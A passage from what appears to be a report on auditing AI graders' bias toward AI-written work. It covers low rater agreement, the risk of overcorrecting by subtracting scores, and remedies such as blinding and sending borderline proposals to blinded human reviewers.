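Spiliopoulou and colleagues had three trained raters score each answer, and the raters' agreement averaged only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is partly because most answers received similar marks, which lowers the measure even when raters usually agree. Auditors should report both the subtraction and the regression, and treat the result with caution if the two differ.

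### When the machine-written work is better

In principle, a correction for authorship that is based on a sound reference removes only the undeserved part of the AI work's lead. This addresses the strong objection to such corrections, which is that they would penalise AI work that deserves its higher score.

The objection holds whenever the reference undervalues AI work. Human experts may dislike the style of AI work, or miss a merit that the AI grader correctly identified. Noisy ratings can have the same effect, as in the regression above. Overcorrecting could do as much damage as the original preference. In the earlier example, a grader with a half-deviation preference gave AI work 71% of the places in the top tenth. Subtracting a full standard deviation from the AI scores, instead of half, would give human work 71%.

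This is a good reason to start with the remedies that treat all authors alike. Blinding, checkable rubrics and judging by results don't require anyone to assume that AI work is worse. Leysen and colleagues similarly argue that a reviewer who doubts an AI-run experiment should examine its code and data more closely, rather than lower its rating because the AI's role was disclosed.

A laboratory can use an estimate of the bias without adjusting any scores. If an audit puts a grader's excess preference for AI proposals between 0.12 and 0.48 points, the laboratory could send every proposal within half a point of the cutoff to human reviewers who aren't told whether a person or an AI wrote it. The reviewers could then keep AI proposals that deserve their place and accept human proposals that the grader undervalued.
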